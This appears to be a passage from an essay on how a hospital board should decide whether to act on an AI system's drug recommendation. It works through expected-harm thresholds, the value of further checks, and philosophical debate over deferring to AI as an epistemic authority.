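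In general, the odds that the system is right must exceed the harm of an error divided by the benefit of a correct answer. The same 91% would be ample if the harm were only three times the benefit, since the threshold would then be 75%. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make a related argument in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, that opaque AI, though often very reliable, can undermine doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts. The board can't get the ratio of harm to benefit from any benchmark. If some members think a clot is less serious than a bleed and put the ratio at 8, they will want to switch at 91%, and checking the system again won't settle their disagreement with the rest.

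### Short of acceptance

The board has four other options:

1. Act reversibly. It can give the new drug to 100 patients and watch them closely.
2. Pay for one more check.
3. Act on the part it has verified. Suppose the system also recommended that patients on the old drug stop taking a common painkiller, and the pharmacists have confirmed the interaction. The board can adopt that advice now.
4. Decline, and keep the old protocol.

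Making the trial smaller does not by itself make it a better bet. With 100 patients instead of 4,000, the expected gain falls to 0.05 bleeds and the expected harm to one clot, so the ratio of harm to gain is still 20. Being able to stop early lowers the ratio. If weekly blood tests let doctors withdraw the drug in time to prevent four-fifths of the clots, the expected harm falls to 0.2 clots, the ratio to 4 and the threshold to 80%, so the board's 91% is enough. Stopping early wouldn't work for a harm that appears only after ten years.

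If the system is right, declining means the hospitals won't prevent the 2 bleeds, but the threshold already accounts for that. People may find it harder to decline once they have read an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. The board can guard against it by writing down its threshold, and what it will do if the threshold isn't met, before anyone opens the recommendation.

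### Choosing the next check

The board should choose the check that best distinguishes between the remaining possibilities. Suppose it puts the odds that the system is right at 10:1, so it expects 100 of 110 recommendations like this one to be right. Of the other 10, suppose 7 are wrong because the trial patients were too different from the hospitals' own patients, many of whom have kidney disease, and 3 are wrong because the system misread the trial results. The table shows how often each check would give a favourable result in each case, and the board's odds after a favourable result.

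| Check | System is right | Patients differ | Results misread | Odds after a favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the system for a fuller explanation | 99% | 99% | 99% | 10:1 |
| Ask a second AI model that has read the same trials | 95% | 90% | 30% | 13:1 |
| Have a statistician recompute the trial results | 95% | 95% | 10% | 14:1 |
| Compare the trial patients with the hospitals' own | 90% | 10% | 90% | 26:1 |
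| Give the drug to 100 patients for a year and see no clots or warning signs | 100% | 37% | 37% | 27:1 |

Only the last two checks can raise the board's odds past 20:1. The 37% is the chance that none of 100 patients would be harmed if the drug harmed one in a hundred, and the 100% assumes that the drug harms nobody if the system is right. Comparing patients gives almost the same odds as the pilot, takes far less time and puts nobody at risk, so the board should do it first.

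A check is worth nothing by itself if its result cannot change the decision. Without further evidence the board would decline, and a favourable report from the statistician would not change that. If the board compares the patients and switches only on a favourable result, it can expect the switch to prevent about 0.4 more bleeds than it causes clots in an average year, so the comparison is worth at most that much in the first year.

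The statistician's check is more valuable after the comparison, because misreading is then the most likely remaining error. If both checks are favourable, the odds rise to about 91:1, a probability of about 99%. Requiring both to be favourable before switching triples the expected benefit, from 0.4 to 1.2 events a year.

The list of possible errors is probably incomplete. Suppose we add to the ten wrong recommendations an eleventh that fails for a reason nobody has thought of and does as well on every check as a right one. The final odds are then about 48:1 instead of 91:1, which is still enough for the board to switch. However many more checks of these kinds the board runs, it can't raise the odds above 100:1, for the same reason that more spot checks couldn't rule out the split hypothesis.

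### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose the board does switch, and the system builds an excellent record over several years. A doctor who disagrees with it about a patient might give up her own view entirely, which is called preemption, or count the system's verdict as one reason among others. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) traces preemption to the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of authority. According to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), Raz held that an authority is legitimate only where deferring to it helps people act better on reasons that already apply to them.

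*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for preemption, which is based on track records. If a source reliably does better than you, you will be right most often by adopting its verdicts, and any compromise with your own opinion will lower your accuracy. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a doctor is right 70% of the time. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right only 80% of the time.

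If the doctor's errors and the system's are independent, the system's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9 and hers has 7/3, so a doctor who weighs the two properly always ends up on the system's side. Her own opinion still changes her confidence. Starting from even odds, she reaches 21:1 (95.5%) when they agree and about 3.9:1 (79%) when they disagree. A doctor who preempts, replacing her own judgment with the system's, is 90% confident in both cases. If an error does 20 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, acting requires about 95.2% confidence. The doctor who weighs can then act when the two agree and look further when they disagree, while the doctor who preempts never reaches the threshold.

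Weighing can also change the verdict. Three independent doctors who are each right 70% of the time have a combined ratio of about 12.7, so if all three disagree with the system, they are slightly more likely to be right than the system.

This advantage depends on the doctor's opinion adding information the system lacks. If she learned her view from the same trials as the system, she may be counting those trials twice. People may also give their own opinions too much weight, and someone who can't help doing so might be right more often by following a rule to defer. Experimental evidence gives some support to staying involved. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Klingbeil and colleagues found that people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. The result may not apply to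 a system that is far more accurate than its users, because their scrutiny would then lead them to reject more correct recommendations.

### Lange's conditions for deferring

Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. First, authorities can overlook something the layperson knows, and an AI system's successes may make users assume it has already taken that into account. Second, preemption can trap people who trust a bad authority, and an AI system gives fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation. Third, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with no reasons. Current language models do express doubt and give reasons, which weakens the last two objections, though their stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

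Lange prefers to count the system's verdict as a strong reason to add to one's own. In practice, users defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which anyone has validated the system. An example would be a question about children when the board's 40 test questions were all about adults.
- Evidence shows that the system is biased or keeps making the same error, such as favouring newer drugs.
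- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as the patients' kidney disease.

In the last situation, the user can weigh the new reason herself or give it to the system and ask for another assessment.

This rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. In an ordinary disagreement, where none of the four conditions applies, the doctor defers just as a preemptionist would. Some preemptionists, including Constantin and Grundmann, already allow people to stop deferring when they learn something that discredits the source, an exception that could cover at least the first two conditions. The remaining dispute is largely about reasons the system has already taken into account. A preemptionist sets them aside, while someone who weighs them asks whether her own reading of them adds anything.

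Lange hopes that conditional deference will also keep doctors from losing their skills, because they must stay alert for exceptions. That seems optimistic if exceptions are rare. A hospital could do more to preserve those skills by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the system's, which would also keep their opinions independent.

He concedes that few current systems meet his conditions, which include sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks and a way for users to notice exceptions. Rigorously tested medical imaging systems come closest.

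### Can an AI system be an authority?

Lange assumes that a system can be an authority without having beliefs, as long as it is reliably better placed than its users to get the answer right. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reject the comparison with human experts. In *Experts or Authorities?*, they argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They think a person who has successfully made a system part of her own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. Any duty to defer would then be to the person and system together. A summary from the University of Zurich, IBME's *New Publication*, adds that they allow AI systems at most weak authority in certain contexts.

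In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) criticizes a popular argument for blind trust, which holds that human experts and AI systems deserve the same trust because a layperson can't follow the reasoning of either. She denies that this shared opacity justifies equal trust. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy between experts and AI systems was meant to show only that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They add that a system may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

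Even if Majszak and Sartori's reply is right, it doesn't justify blind trust. Opacity is at most an obstacle that the two kinds of source share, and trust in either has to be justified by evidence of reliability. Biologists can't follow how AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, but they have good reason to rely on it because researchers have compared its predictions with measured structures. Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) similarly argues that a sound record can justify trust in a system nobody can explain. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, is less satisfied, because opaque AI systems don't fit easily into the usual account, in which scientists depend on one another through networks of trust. A hospital can ask a doctor to answer for a mistake, but it has to decide in advance who will answer for an AI system's mistakes.

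The board's calculation doesn't depend on this dispute, since the ratio of 5 would be the same if the recommendation came from a laboratory test. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing what it says on its authority, and the board has used only evidence. But whether the system understands medicine matters for cases unlike those the board has tested. A good haematologist notices when a patient differs from those in the trials, whereas a thermometer outside its working range just gives a wrong reading.

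The board can test whether the system notices when a trial doesn't apply to a patient. It takes 20 settled cases and changes one fact in each so that the relevant trial no longer applies, for example by adding severe kidney disease. It then counts how often the system changes its recommendation or warns that the trial doesn't cover the patient. The board also changes an irrelevant fact in 20 other cases, to count false alarms. If the system catches 18 of the first 20 and objects to only 2 of the others, the doctors can treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the trial applies. If it catches only 5, they will have to check for mismatches themselves.
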